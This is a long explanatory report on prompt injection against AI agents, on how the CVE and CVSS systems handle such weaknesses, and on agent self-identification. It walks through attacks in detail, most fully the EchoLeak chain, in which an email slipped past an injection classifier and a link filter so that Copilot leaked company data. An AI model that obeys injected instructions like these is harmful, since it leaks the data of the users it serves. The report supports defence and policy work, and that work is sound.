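# Shared vulnerability databases and common standards for AI agents: reporting prompt injection, identifying agents and recording consent

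## Prompt injection, agents and the two meanings of disclosure

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that takes actions for a user through tools such as a browser, an email account or a code editor. It can buy a train ticket as well as answer questions about trains. The category is broad, and *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) includes browsers that navigate pages by themselves, chatbots that search the web, and small custom programs that copy product data from online shops. All of these read text written by strangers, and some of that text contains instructions aimed at the agent. Language models cannot reliably distinguish these instructions from the user's. Text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions is called a prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022.

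Developers of agents have to decide how to share what they know about these attacks, because the same hidden sentence may work on several companies' products. They also have to decide what an agent must tell the people and websites it deals with: that it is an AI, whom it acts for, and what its user agreed to. Ordinary software and commerce have dealt with similar problems for decades, through arrangements such as the CVE list, a public catalogue that numbers each known vulnerability, and the security rules that card companies require shops to follow. How well such arrangements carry over to agents depends partly on how the attack works.

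### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise an email from a caterer. The email confirms lunch for Thursday and ends with a request for any AI system reading it to add a short poem about soup at the end of the summary.

1. The assistant's software fetches the email and assembles a prompt. The prompt holds the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the text of the email, with markers that label each part by its source.
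2. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text.
3. The model predicts a likely next token from everything that came before, adds it to the sequence and repeats. No component sorts the sequence beforehand into orders to carry out and material to summarise.
4. Training has made the model likely to respond to a request by fulfilling it. The caterer's line has the form of a request, so the summary may end with a poem.

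The poem is harmless, but an agent acts through the same channel. The model writes a command for a tool, and the software around it runs the command. If the assistant can send mail, an instruction to email a copy of the inbox takes the same path as the line about soup.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with an older attack, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the entry separate from the command so that the database can never interpret it as an instruction. A language model has no comparable separation, because inside it "there is only ever 'next token'". David C therefore thinks developers may never fully fix prompt injection, and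 advises them to limit what a system can do once an attack succeeds. Writing from inside Google, Gavish (2026) takes much the same view in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) classes the markers that label each part of a prompt as useful engineering practice that creates no hard security boundary. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found a reason the markers don't create one. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers for five roles, including user and tool output, and trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then put text that sounded like a user inside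 the marker for tool output. In three of the models they tested, the classifier still gave "user" an average probability of 79 to 88 percent.

Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose with the measured confusion, from 2 percent at the lowest level to 70 percent at the highest. The agents ran on models from 2025, most of which ignored a plain injected command at least 98 percent of the time. Newer models may well do better, but Ye and colleagues argue that models resist injection largely by recognising familiar attacks, which helps little against unfamiliar ones.

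### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The caterer's line is an indirect prompt injection. Google (2025) uses this term when the attacker hides commands in an outside source such as an email, a document or a calendar invite, and calls the injection direct when the attacker types them into the prompt. The victim of a direct injection is usually the company that runs the chatbot, while the victim of an indirect one is usually a user whose agent reads, for example, a web page containing hidden commands. That user has done nothing unusual and may never see the text.

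Jailbreaking means getting a model to produce what its developer has trained it to refuse, such as a recipe for an illegal drug. Writers disagree about how it relates to prompt injection. Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?* treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, in line with the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks security risks. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection only if the text impersonates a more privileged source, such as the developer's own instructions. The distinction affects who should receive a report. A jailbreak mainly concerns whoever trained the model, while an indirect injection can involve the model, the email program and every tool the agent can reach, and these may belong to different companies.

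### Flaws, hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents

People who report problems in AI systems use four overlapping terms: flaw, incident, hazard and vulnerability. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a common report form, defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. An incident is a real event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. The paper's definitions of hazard and vulnerability share the same core wording: a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Safety engineers say "hazard" and security professionals say "vulnerability".

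A case from early December 2026 shows how hard the sorting can be. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes a developer, posting as ZengLeiPro on the Chinese forum V2EX, whose AI agent was running routine queries through Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool. After about an hour, the queries began to fail. Some returned 7,153 bytes of English text asking the agent for the computer's login name and public IP address, and for the agent's own name, model and instructions, none of which the queries needed. Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent the text, called it a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, and promised to stop returning such prompts. There is no evidence that any agent handed over the data.

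If an agent would obey text like that, it has a flaw, whether or not anyone ever exploits it. If the agent also has access to configuration files and is connected to a service that requests their contents, a safety engineer would call the combination a hazard and a security engineer would call it a vulnerability. It is less clear whether there was an incident. Nobody has shown that data leaked, but a policy violation is enough under the definition, and a customer could reasonably say that a cloud provider breaks an implicit policy when it slips instructions to the customer's software. If an agent had complied, all four words (flaw, hazard, vulnerability and incident) would fit the same event. It would still be unclear whose vulnerability it was, since Alibaba Cloud's service worked as the company intended and the weakness was in somebody else's agent.

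### Telling developers about a weakness, and telling people about an agent

"Disclosure" has two unrelated meanings in this field, and the Alibaba Cloud case involves both. Vulnerability disclosure means telling a developer, and later the public, about a security weakness. ZengLeiPro's forum post was a public vulnerability disclosure. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder reports the weakness privately first and publishes it after a fix or an agreed deadline. Agent disclosure means that an agent tells a person or a website that it is an AI system and, where relevant, whom it acts for. Alibaba Cloud tried to extract an agent disclosure when it asked for the agent's name and model.

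Other site owners do the same on a smaller scale. Khodayari and colleagues found 3,096 pieces of text planted to expose AI bots. Most are instructions for any AI that reads the page to include a particular word in its reply, and they appear in sign-up forms, forums and support chats. So the two kinds of disclosure are connected in practice. Some website owners plant prompt injections because they cannot tell which visitors are agents, and they would have less reason to do so if agents identified themselves reliably.

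### Weaknesses in AI systems and bugs that AI finds

A second confusion concerns institutions. Since April 2026, when Anthropic introduced its Claude Mythos Preview model, AI systems have been finding bugs in ordinary software faster than anyone can repair them. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that the year's count of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities passed 100,000 on November 13, more than double the total for 2025. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, cites a researcher's count of thousands of reports and 217 fixes in seven months under Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations use the model to secure their software. In these cases AI finds bugs in conventional code, whereas with prompt injection the weakness is in the AI system itself.

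The US government's new clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, deals with software bugs that AI finds. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* places it in the Treasury Department, with support from the Pentagon and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA. The law firm Wiley's *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* gives its goal as coordinating the disclosure and repair of "AI-discovered software vulnerabilities", and the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) adds the distribution of security patches. HackerOne's *What You Need to Know About the New AI Executive Order* instead opens its account of the clearinghouse with vulnerabilities in advanced AI systems, and suggests that the government designed it to address them. The mistake is easy to make, even for a company that runs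 vulnerability reporting programmes. A clearinghouse that distributes patches has little to distribute for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions contained in a third party's text.

AI products also contain ordinary coding errors. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, describes one that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant's extension waited for a user's click before running certain built-in tasks but never checked that the click was real, so another extension could forge one and have Claude read the user's email. A programmer can fix this by adding the missing check, and the existing systems for handling software vulnerabilities suit it well.

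### How common indirect injection is

Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections. That half contained 1.2 billion web addresses. They checked the matches in groups, partly by hand, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages in a million. Two further sources, which scan servers rather than follow links, brought the total to 15,387. Of these, 95 percent came from 54 templates reused with small changes.

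The largest group of injections, 8,894, is meant to disrupt the AI system, typically by telling it to output random numbers or other garbage. Another 4,093 are meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and only 13 are meant to steal information. The injections seldom worked. In 5,200 trials on 13 models, compliance peaked at 8 percent, for smaller models that received the page as plain text, and fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 percent when the page's structure was preserved.

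Other scans found a similar pattern but different numbers. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026), a study by a company that sells security for agents, examined the headers of 217 million web responses. Headers are technical information that comes before a page's content and that browsers don't display. The study found 7,959 sites with headers aimed at AI agents but only 30 injection attempts. Khodayari and colleagues counted thousands of injections in headers, but they treated every match there as an injection and counted each page separately, so one site could add many to the total.

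Google's scan of Common Crawl, published in April 2026, found that malicious injections rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no underlying count and judged most of what it found to be pranks or experiments. By July, the security firm Zscaler had found sites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments, according to *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026).

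All these scans search public pages for known wording, so they miss new phrasing and anything sent through email or other private channels, which a serious attacker would have good reason to use. Practitioners worry about prompt injection more than the counts would suggest. According to Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, they put it first in OWASP's August 2026 ranking of risks, although it would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that security teams work hard to stop injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. This is plausible but hard for an outsider to test, because the evidence of blocked attacks is in the logs of the companies that blocked them.

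### Two coordination problems

Each developer sees only the attacks on its own products. Longpre and colleagues found that organisations which receive reports of AI flaws do not pass them on by default, so a researcher who finds a flaw affecting five companies' systems has to report it five times. Developers may keep quiet because a report can embarrass the company and help attackers, and a weakness with no complete fix has no obvious date after which it is safe to publish. How much this silence harms other developers depends on whether an attack on one model also works on theirs. Attackers reuse templates heavily, which suggests that a shared list would catch many of today's crude attacks. However, David C warns against relying on such lists, since an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways.

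The other problem is commercial. A shopping agent that identifies itself to every website and asks its user to approve each purchase will lose some users to a rival that passes for an ordinary browser and buys without asking. Websites that dislike agents can block the first agent, and its users have to keep answering questions. Both developers might prefer a market in which every agent identified itself and asked, because websites would set fewer traps and users would have more reason to trust the products, but neither wants to go first. It is uncertain how many customers a developer would lose by going first, and some users may prefer an agent that asks.

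The two problems need different remedies. A channel for sharing attacks helps somewhat even if only half the developers join, because its members still learn from each other. An agreement on agent disclosure and consent is much more fragile, because a single large developer that doesn't join can take customers from those that follow it.

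## The CVE program: how software vulnerabilities came to share one list

In the 1990s a web program called phf, an online phone book, had a bug that let outsiders run commands on the server. Security specialists knew the bug well but had no common name for it. *A Progress Report on the CVE Initiative*, by Martin, Christey and Baker, lists the names that twelve organisations used in 1998, among them "http_escshellcmd", "#107–cgi-phf" and "PHF Attacks–fun and games for the whole family". An administrator who had a scanner from one company and an alarm system from another could not easily tell whether two warnings concerned the same bug. Route Fifty's *Mitre publishes a dictionary of security threats* (2000) explained that administrators who were unsure which problem they had could not apply the fix.

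MITRE, a non-profit company that does technical work for the US government, created the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list to give each bug a single public number. The phf bug was numbered CVE-1999-0067.

### A list of names

Mann and Christey (1999) proposed the list in *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities* while trying to connect MITRE's own security tools. Each tool had its own database, and to combine them someone had to read the descriptions and match the entries by hand for every pair of databases. Twelve databases would need 66 sets of matches this way, but only twelve if each database is matched to a common list.

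Mann and Christey wanted the list to link other databases "and nothing more". A CVE ID lets two people confirm that they are talking about the same bug, but it doesn't indicate how dangerous the bug is, whether anyone is exploiting it or how to fix it. They kept the scope this narrow partly because experts could not agree on how to classify vulnerabilities, and a plain list would be useful in the meantime. Their precedent was chemistry, where Lavoisier's list of 33 elements appeared in 1787, more than 80 years before Mendeleev's periodic table. Martin and colleagues explain that MITRE also wanted to avoid competing with the databases that security companies were selling, because it needed those companies to adopt the numbers.

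The list opened to the public in September 1999 with 321 entries, according to the CVE Program's *History*. Some companies did not plan to use it right away. Marcus Ranum, whose team made a tool for detecting intrusions, called the list a good start but doubted that his team would rewrite its alerts to use CVE numbers, because they would first have to add over 500 items to the list (quoted in Doty, 1999, *The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures taxonomy*).

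At first, MITRE's analysts prepared each entry and a board of outside experts then voted on it, which was slow. In the summer of 2000, ten organisations handed over their databases, which held about 8,400 items. By September 2001, the analysts had turned these into 563 proposed entries. They had discarded 2,500 items, mostly duplicates, and another 3,900 were too vague to use without more information from the organisations that had sent them.

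The program now leaves most of this work to CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), organisations that may assign CVE IDs within a stated scope, such as a software company's own products. There were more than 530 CNAs in August 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026).

### One bug, from private report to patch

Suppose a researcher discovers that a room-booking program for public libraries copies whatever a visitor types into its search box straight into a database command. This flaw, an SQL injection vulnerability, lets anyone on the internet read members' home addresses. The researcher writes privately to the supplier, naming the version and listing the steps to reproduce the flaw.

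Two international standards describe what the supplier should do next, though a small supplier may never have heard of them. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how the supplier receives reports from outsiders and publishes security advisories, which tell users what is vulnerable and what to do about it. ISO/IEC 30111 covers the work inside the company, from confirming the bug and finding its cause to releasing a fix.

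If the supplier does not reply, the researcher can turn to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which looks for the right contact and passes messages between the two sides. A coordinator is even more useful when a bug affects many suppliers, because a supplier that publishes early exposes the others' customers.

The two sides also need a publication date. CERT/CC normally publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for bugs in widely used software, allows 90 days, and holds back the details for another 30 if the supplier releases a fix in time. Forty-five days is plenty of time to correct one line in a booking program, but may be far too short for a phone maker whose patch has to pass through several other companies. The CVE Program itself imposes no deadline or other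 disclosure policy.

Meanwhile, someone has to obtain a CVE number. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the CNA whose scope fits best, usually the supplier, has the first chance to assign it. The booking company is too small to be a CNA, so the researcher asks a CNA of last resort, such as MITRE.

The rules are stricter once a bug is public, so a supplier cannot keep it off the list just by ignoring it. If the CNA in charge refuses to assign a number, or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root decides whether the bug is a vulnerability. If it is, the Root must have another CNA assign the number within a further 72 hours.

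On the agreed day, the supplier releases its patch and advisory, and the CNA publishes the CVE record. The CNA must publish the record within 72 hours of making the CVE number public. The record must name at least one product that is or may be vulnerable, describe the bug in English, give its type or cause, and link to at least one public source. The program recommends taking the type from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's catalogue of kinds of weakness. SQL injection is CWE-89, and prompt injection is CWE-1427.

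Many records also include a severity score from 0 to 10. The score follows the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, an international association of security teams. The person scoring the bug answers fixed questions, such as whether an attacker needs an account, and a formula converts the answers into a score. Under version 3.1, the library bug gets a base score of 7.5 because anyone can use it remotely to read all the data. If attackers could also change and delete the data, it would get 9.8. The base score does not reflect how likely an attack is or how much it would harm a particular library.

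Finally, the US standards agency NIST may "enrich" the record in its National Vulnerability Database (NVD) by adding a severity score and a machine-readable list of affected products. The library's scanner compares this list with the programs on the library's computers and alerts an administrator, who installs the patch. Until the patch is installed, the library is in more danger than before the record was published, because attackers can read the record too.

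### Does publication do more good than harm?

Advocates of full disclosure accept that danger and would publish every detail at once, because suppliers tend to ignore private reports and users who know about a bug can at least switch the program off. At the other extreme, some people think researchers should keep most bugs to themselves, since attackers might never find them. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure gives the supplier time to prepare a fix and relies on the deadline to make sure it does.

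Publishing a vulnerability seems to make suppliers patch it faster. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) combined records from CERT/CC and from SecurityFocus, a company whose mailing list often carried bugs before any fix existed. The study found that disclosure made suppliers 137 percent more likely to patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Suppliers patched severe bugs sooner than mild ones, and open-source projects were quicker than companies with closed code. Suppliers were also slower to patch bugs that CERT/CC had not handled, which suggests that a coordinator does more than set a deadline. The work was published in a journal in 2010 as *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*.

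The study is observational, so other factors may affect its result. People may publish at once when a supplier is known to be slow or when the fix is easy, and these habits would bias the result in opposite directions. The study also measures how soon patches appear, not how many break-ins they prevent.

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a paper from 2004, asks about the break-ins. Imagine that a researcher is the first person to find a bug. If the researcher publishes, attackers use the notice to break into machines that nobody has patched yet, at a cost Rescorla calls C_pub. If the researcher keeps quiet, there is no cost unless an attacker finds the same bug, which has probability p_r. In that case the attacker first exploits it in secret, at a cost C_priv, until somebody notices and the public phase follows as before. Publishing therefore lowers the expected cost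 only if

p_r × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If secret exploitation costs a quarter as much as public exploitation, for example, the chance of rediscovery has to be above 80 percent.

Rescorla estimated this chance from how quickly programs run out of bugs. If a program has a limited stock of bugs and researchers are using it up, they should find fewer each year, and somebody else would probably have found any given bug soon. Rescorla used the May 2003 edition of ICAT, a NIST index built on CVE numbers. After cleaning the data, he had 1,391 vulnerabilities whose age he could estimate.

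He found little sign that the stock of undiscovered bugs was shrinking. The rate of discovery showed no reliable decline in any of the four programs he examined separately, including Windows NT 4.0. When he grouped bugs by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. He also pooled all the data, knowing this would exaggerate any decline, and the resulting curve implied that half of the bugs would be found in a little under three years.

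Even under this favourable estimate, publishing bugs was not worthwhile. Keeping a bug secret postpones the harm even if attackers eventually rediscover every bug (p_r = 1), and economists count future costs at less than present ones. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, secret exploitation would have to add at least 12 percent to the cost of a bug to make publishing it worthwhile, and at 12 percent a year it would have to add 52 percent. Rescorla thought even a 10 percent increase unlikely, because secrets of this kind tend to leak within about a month, while users take far longer to patch.

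He claimed that the evidence did not show a benefit large enough to justify the effort, but he did not conclude that researchers should stop, and he limited his claim to routine bugs of known types. He also left out the possibility that embarrassment makes suppliers write safer software, for which he knew of no good data. The findings of Arora and colleagues do not settle that question, because a supplier can patch quickly and still repeat the mistake in its next product.

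The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that people find bugs at random. Thor Lancelot Simon objected on a mailing list in June 2004 that, in his experience, different people tend to find the same ones. Rescorla replied that the question was open and needed more study. In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment did find that the stock of bugs in the operating system OpenBSD was shrinking. A later analysis with more data showed that the decline began later and was slower than he first estimated.

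AI has probably changed both sides of Rescorla's inequality. On 30 July 2026 the program held a forum on bugs found by AI. According to the forum notes (CVE Program, 2026), companies find a bug themselves and then receive a report of the same bug from an outsider months later. Attackers can run similar models on the same code, so a researcher who keeps quiet now has less reason to expect a bug to stay hidden. But participants also reported that AI helps people write exploits faster, which makes it riskier to publish a bug while patches are still going out. It is unclear which effect is larger, though both make fast patching more valuable.

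### Money, volume and AI-found bugs

The US cybersecurity agency CISA is the CVE Program's only funder, and its contract with MITRE nearly ran out in April 2025. According to SC Media's *AI, funding concerns threaten future of CVE program* (2026), this prompted others to launch their own systems for allocating numbers. If these systems diverged, administrators would again have to deal with several names for one bug. So far this has not happened on a large scale, and the European Union's vulnerability database is built around CVE IDs.

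CISA's Lindsey Cerkovnik told a conference in April 2026 that "Funding has never been an issue", as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reported. That is hard to reconcile with the program's near-lapse in 2025. By August, Cerkovnik was acknowledging that the episode had reminded CISA of the program's value.

The volume of records is now the more pressing problem. The program published 48,171 in 2025. By mid-April 2026, Jerry Gamblin, then an engineer at Cisco, had counted 18,247 that year, 27.9 percent more than in the same period of 2025. GitHub, a CNA that hosts much of the world's open-source code, had already published more than 7,000 CVE IDs by early August.

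GitHub's Madison Ficorilli said that many AI-generated reports in the first four months of the year were wrong. Later ones were mostly valid. But the remaining errors had become so convincing that it was sometimes easier to fix a supposed bug than to find out whether it existed.

The NVD fell behind first, with a backlog that dates from early 2024, well before the latest AI models. Submissions grew by 263 percent between 2020 and 2025. Staff enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45 percent more than in any earlier year, but that was still not enough. On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to enrich every record (NIST, 2026). NIST's Harold Booth said "our ability to keep up is just not there" (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

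NIST now gives priority to records with the widest impact, including bugs that attackers are known to be exploiting. The rest still appear in the database, but NIST adds details to them only if a user asks and staff have time. It moved its backlog of records from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled", and it no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the CNA has supplied one. A bug in an obscure booking program will now wait for those details, and the library's scanner may miss it unless the CNA fills in the product details properly.

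More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for the July forum. Some said they were receiving ten times as many reports as before, and the most common complaint was about triage, which means deciding which reports are real and which are urgent. AI helped draft records and reproduce bugs, though open-source maintainers in particular said it had saved them little manual work. The organisers treated their poll as a trial run, and people with a backlog were presumably more likely to attend, so the answers are a poor guide to the average team.

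Some speakers thought the alarm was overdone. Gamblin argued that CVE is a naming system, so a longer list mainly shows that people are documenting more bugs, and only a small share of them ever need urgent attention. He is right that the count is a bad measure of danger, but someone still has to read the reports to find the urgent ones. Katie Noble, a member of the program's board who leads product security incident response at Intel, said in August that she did not think the program could keep up.

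The program's revised CNA rules, in force since 25 August 2026, make fairly small changes. A CNA must offer a way to request a number without accepting terms that restrict disclosure, or it loses its right to be the first to assign one. CNAs should coordinate with one another before numbering a bug that is already public, which should prevent some duplicates. They can also publish a record before identifying the type of bug, provided they add the type later.

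A more ambitious pilot scheme gives OpenAI and Anthropic temporary status as CNAs, so that they can number bugs their models find in certain software. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets a six-month trial period and requires a person to validate each finding. The company must also supply evidence that others can reproduce, notify the supplier before publishing and propose a fix where feasible. The government's clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, is a separate response to the same surge.

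The AI companies may not number bugs in the products of a supplier that is itself a CNA. Other suppliers can choose a CNA, and an AI company may assign the number only if no CNA has done so after 72 hours. It should also not number bugs that matter only in installations nobody supports or would realistically run.

The conditions shift much of the checking to the companies that produce the findings, which have more money and computing power than volunteer maintainers. The risk is that these companies also benefit from reporting many discoveries, so the review at the end will need to count how many of their records others later dispute or reject.

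### What a shared list needs

The CVE system developed around software that suppliers ship to customers in numbered versions. A record must name a product and should identify the vulnerable versions, so that users can check whether they have one. This works badly for a service that runs only on the supplier's own computers, because the supplier can change it for everyone at once, and customers have no version to look up and no update to install. The CNA rules allow records for these services but require a special tag. Many AI agents are services of this kind. The rules also forbid a CNA to reject a bug merely because it involves AI.

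The fault also has to be reproducible. The researcher's steps should produce the library's member list every time, on any copy of the same version, and should stop producing it after the patch. But a language model may respond differently to the same text on different attempts. If an injected instruction works once in twenty tries, a supplier may fail to reproduce it. After changing the model, the supplier needs many more tries to be confident that the attack has stopped working.

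Somebody must be responsible for the product, to repair it and to direct the report to the right CNA. Forum participants described AI tools finding bugs in abandoned projects where nobody knew who should assign the CVE ID. Responsibility also affects how many IDs are assigned. Products that share the same faulty code share one ID, while products whose programmers made the same mistake separately should normally get one each. This rule is easy enough to apply when engineers can point to the code, but harder for an email assistant, where one company may supply the model and another the program that gives it access to the inbox.

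The last requirement is a fix, although under the rules CNAs should assign a number whether or not one is available. The number is useful mostly because of the patch. The supplier uses the 45 or 90 days to write it, and the administrator consults the record to find which version to install. If David C is right that developers may never fully fix prompt injection, a deadline can pass with nothing for the administrator to install, and publication then reveals to attackers a weakness that users can only work around.

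## EchoLeak and Comment and Control: prompt injections with and without a CVE number

In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research group of a security company, told Microsoft that a single email could make its office assistant leak a company's files. That October, the researcher Aonan Guan told Anthropic that the title of a proposed code change could make its code-reviewing agent publish a project's access keys. Both attacks were indirect prompt injections, and each company rated the weakness in its own product critical.

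Microsoft assigned a CVE number to EchoLeak, Aim Labs' attack, even though customers had no fix to install. Guan extended his attack, Comment and Control, to agents from Google and GitHub. When he published it in April 2026, none of the three companies had assigned it a CVE number, although some users were still running vulnerable versions.

### EchoLeak: from an email to a leak

To answer an employee's question, Microsoft 365 Copilot searches the emails and files the employee can open and adds relevant passages to the model's prompt. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how Aim Labs got an email from a stranger into that prompt and used it to extract company data.

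1. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions. Microsoft had a classifier to catch prompt injections, but the attacker words the email as an ordinary request to its human reader, and the classifier lets it through.
2. Some time later, the employee asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot's search picks up the email along with internal documents.
3. Copilot follows the instructions. It selects sensitive details from the documents and writes them into the web address of an image in its answer. Microsoft had a filter to remove links to outside sites, but the filter missed a less common way of writing them.
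4. The chat window tries to load the image. The browser would refuse to contact an unknown site, but it trusts a Microsoft Teams service that fetches any address it receives. Teams passes the data to the attacker.

The employee doesn't click anything and sees, at worst, a broken image. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, adds that the researchers filled the email with passages on common office topics, such as leave of absence, so that Copilot would retrieve it for many questions.

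Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection used to take data from a working product. Willison, a programmer who has followed these attacks for years, did not think it was nearly as new. He had seen the same weakness in a dozen products, each with access to private data, exposure to a stranger's text and a way to send data out. In the pattern he describes, the victim still has to click a link, so Aim Labs' main advance was removing the click. Nobody is known to have used EchoLeak in a real attack.

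Microsoft reserved CVE-2025-32711 on 9 April 2025, while it was still working on a fix. It finished the fix on its own servers in May and published its advisory on 11 June, the day Aim Labs published the research. The process took more than four months, longer than the 90 days that Google's Project Zero allows.

Rescorla objects to publishing vulnerabilities because attackers use the notice against machines that nobody has patched yet. This objection has little force here because no unpatched copies of Copilot remained by June. The notice could still help someone attack a similar assistant from another company.

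### Where the 9.3 comes from

Microsoft rated EchoLeak under version 3.1 of CVSS, the 0-to-10 severity scale. The official record, reproduced in the database GCVE (2025), gives the ratings as a string of abbreviations called a vector. It starts with AV:N, which means the attack vector is the network. Each abbreviation stands for the answer to one question, and CVSS attaches a weight to most of the answers.

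| Metric | Microsoft's rating | Meaning | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Network | The attacker can be anywhere on the internet | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low | The attack needs no special circumstances | 0.77 |
| Privileges required (PR) | None | The attacker needs no account | 0.85 |
| User interaction (UI) | None | The victim does not have to take part | 0.85 |
| Scope (S) | Changed | Damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component | Selects the formula |
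| Confidentiality (C) | High | The attacker can read highly sensitive data | 0.56 |
| Integrity (I) | Low | The attacker can alter some data | 0.22 |
| Availability (A) | None | The service keeps running | 0 |

Multiplying the weights for attack vector, complexity, privileges and user interaction by a constant gives the exploitability score:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

The weights for confidentiality, integrity and availability combine into one figure between 0 and 1:

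1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) = 0.6568

When the scope is "changed", CVSS turns that figure into an impact score as follows:

7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)^15 = 4.717

It then adds the two scores and raises the total by 8 percent:

1.08 × (3.887 + 4.717) = 9.29

CVSS always rounds up to one decimal place, so the result is 9.3. Scores of 9.0 and above count as critical.

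The US National Vulnerability Database scored the same flaw 7.5 under the same system, equal to the library's SQL injection. It rated the scope as unchanged and the effect on integrity as none. The scope rating accounts for 1.1 points of the difference and the integrity rating for the other 0.7. Either view of the scope is defensible, because it is hard to draw a boundary around an assistant whose job is to read a whole company's email and files.

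Microsoft's rating of "none" for user interaction is also debatable. The employee doesn't have to click anything, but does have to ask Copilot a question before the attack can work. If Microsoft had counted that question as interaction, the score would have been 8.2.

The vector in the record also includes three optional metrics that adjust the score for later developments. Microsoft used them to record that no working exploit was known, that an official fix existed and that the report was confirmed. These ratings multiply the score by 0.91, 0.95 and 1, which lowers it to 8.1. Taking off only 5 percent for an official fix makes sense when customers still have to patch their software, but Microsoft had already repaired the only copy.

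Another automated score, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, is even more misleading. It estimates the chance that attackers will try to exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. On 16 November 2026, eighteen months after the fix, it gave EchoLeak a 7 percent chance, higher than for about 94 percent of other vulnerabilities. A security team that sorted its work by this score would put a vulnerability that was already fixed near the top.

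### What customers can do with the number

EchoLeak's CVE record has a dash in place of the vulnerable version and carries the tag for products that run only on the supplier's servers. The CVE Board, which oversees the CVE Program, calls such cases "no-action CVEs". In January 2025 it planned to propose a conference panel on them, according to its minutes (CVE Board, 2025).

Customers with no patch to install may still have reason to check whether they were attacked. Someone could have used the weakness before May 2025, and a company that knows about it can search its old email for messages that tried to exploit it. Microsoft found no evidence of attacks, but customers who never heard of the weakness could not have looked for themselves.

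From the record alone, they would not have known what to look for. In its one-sentence description, "Ai command injection" lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. The record links to Aim Labs' write-up, which has the details. At the CVE Program's forum in July 2026, Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys argued that CVE information should show how weaknesses combine into an attack. EchoLeak combined at least four weaknesses, none of which appears in its record.

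Amazon has found a better way to fill in the version field. In November 2026 it published a record for Kiro Web, an online coding environment in which crafted text could make an agent run an attacker's commands. The record, reproduced in CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, gives dates, 18 May to 30 October 2026, in place of a version number. Anyone who used Kiro Web between those dates can tell that they were exposed. According to the record, customers need to do nothing. Microsoft's October 2025 record for a later Copilot weakness again has only a dash in the version field, as the CVE Program's *Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) shows.

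### Comment and Control: one method, three companies

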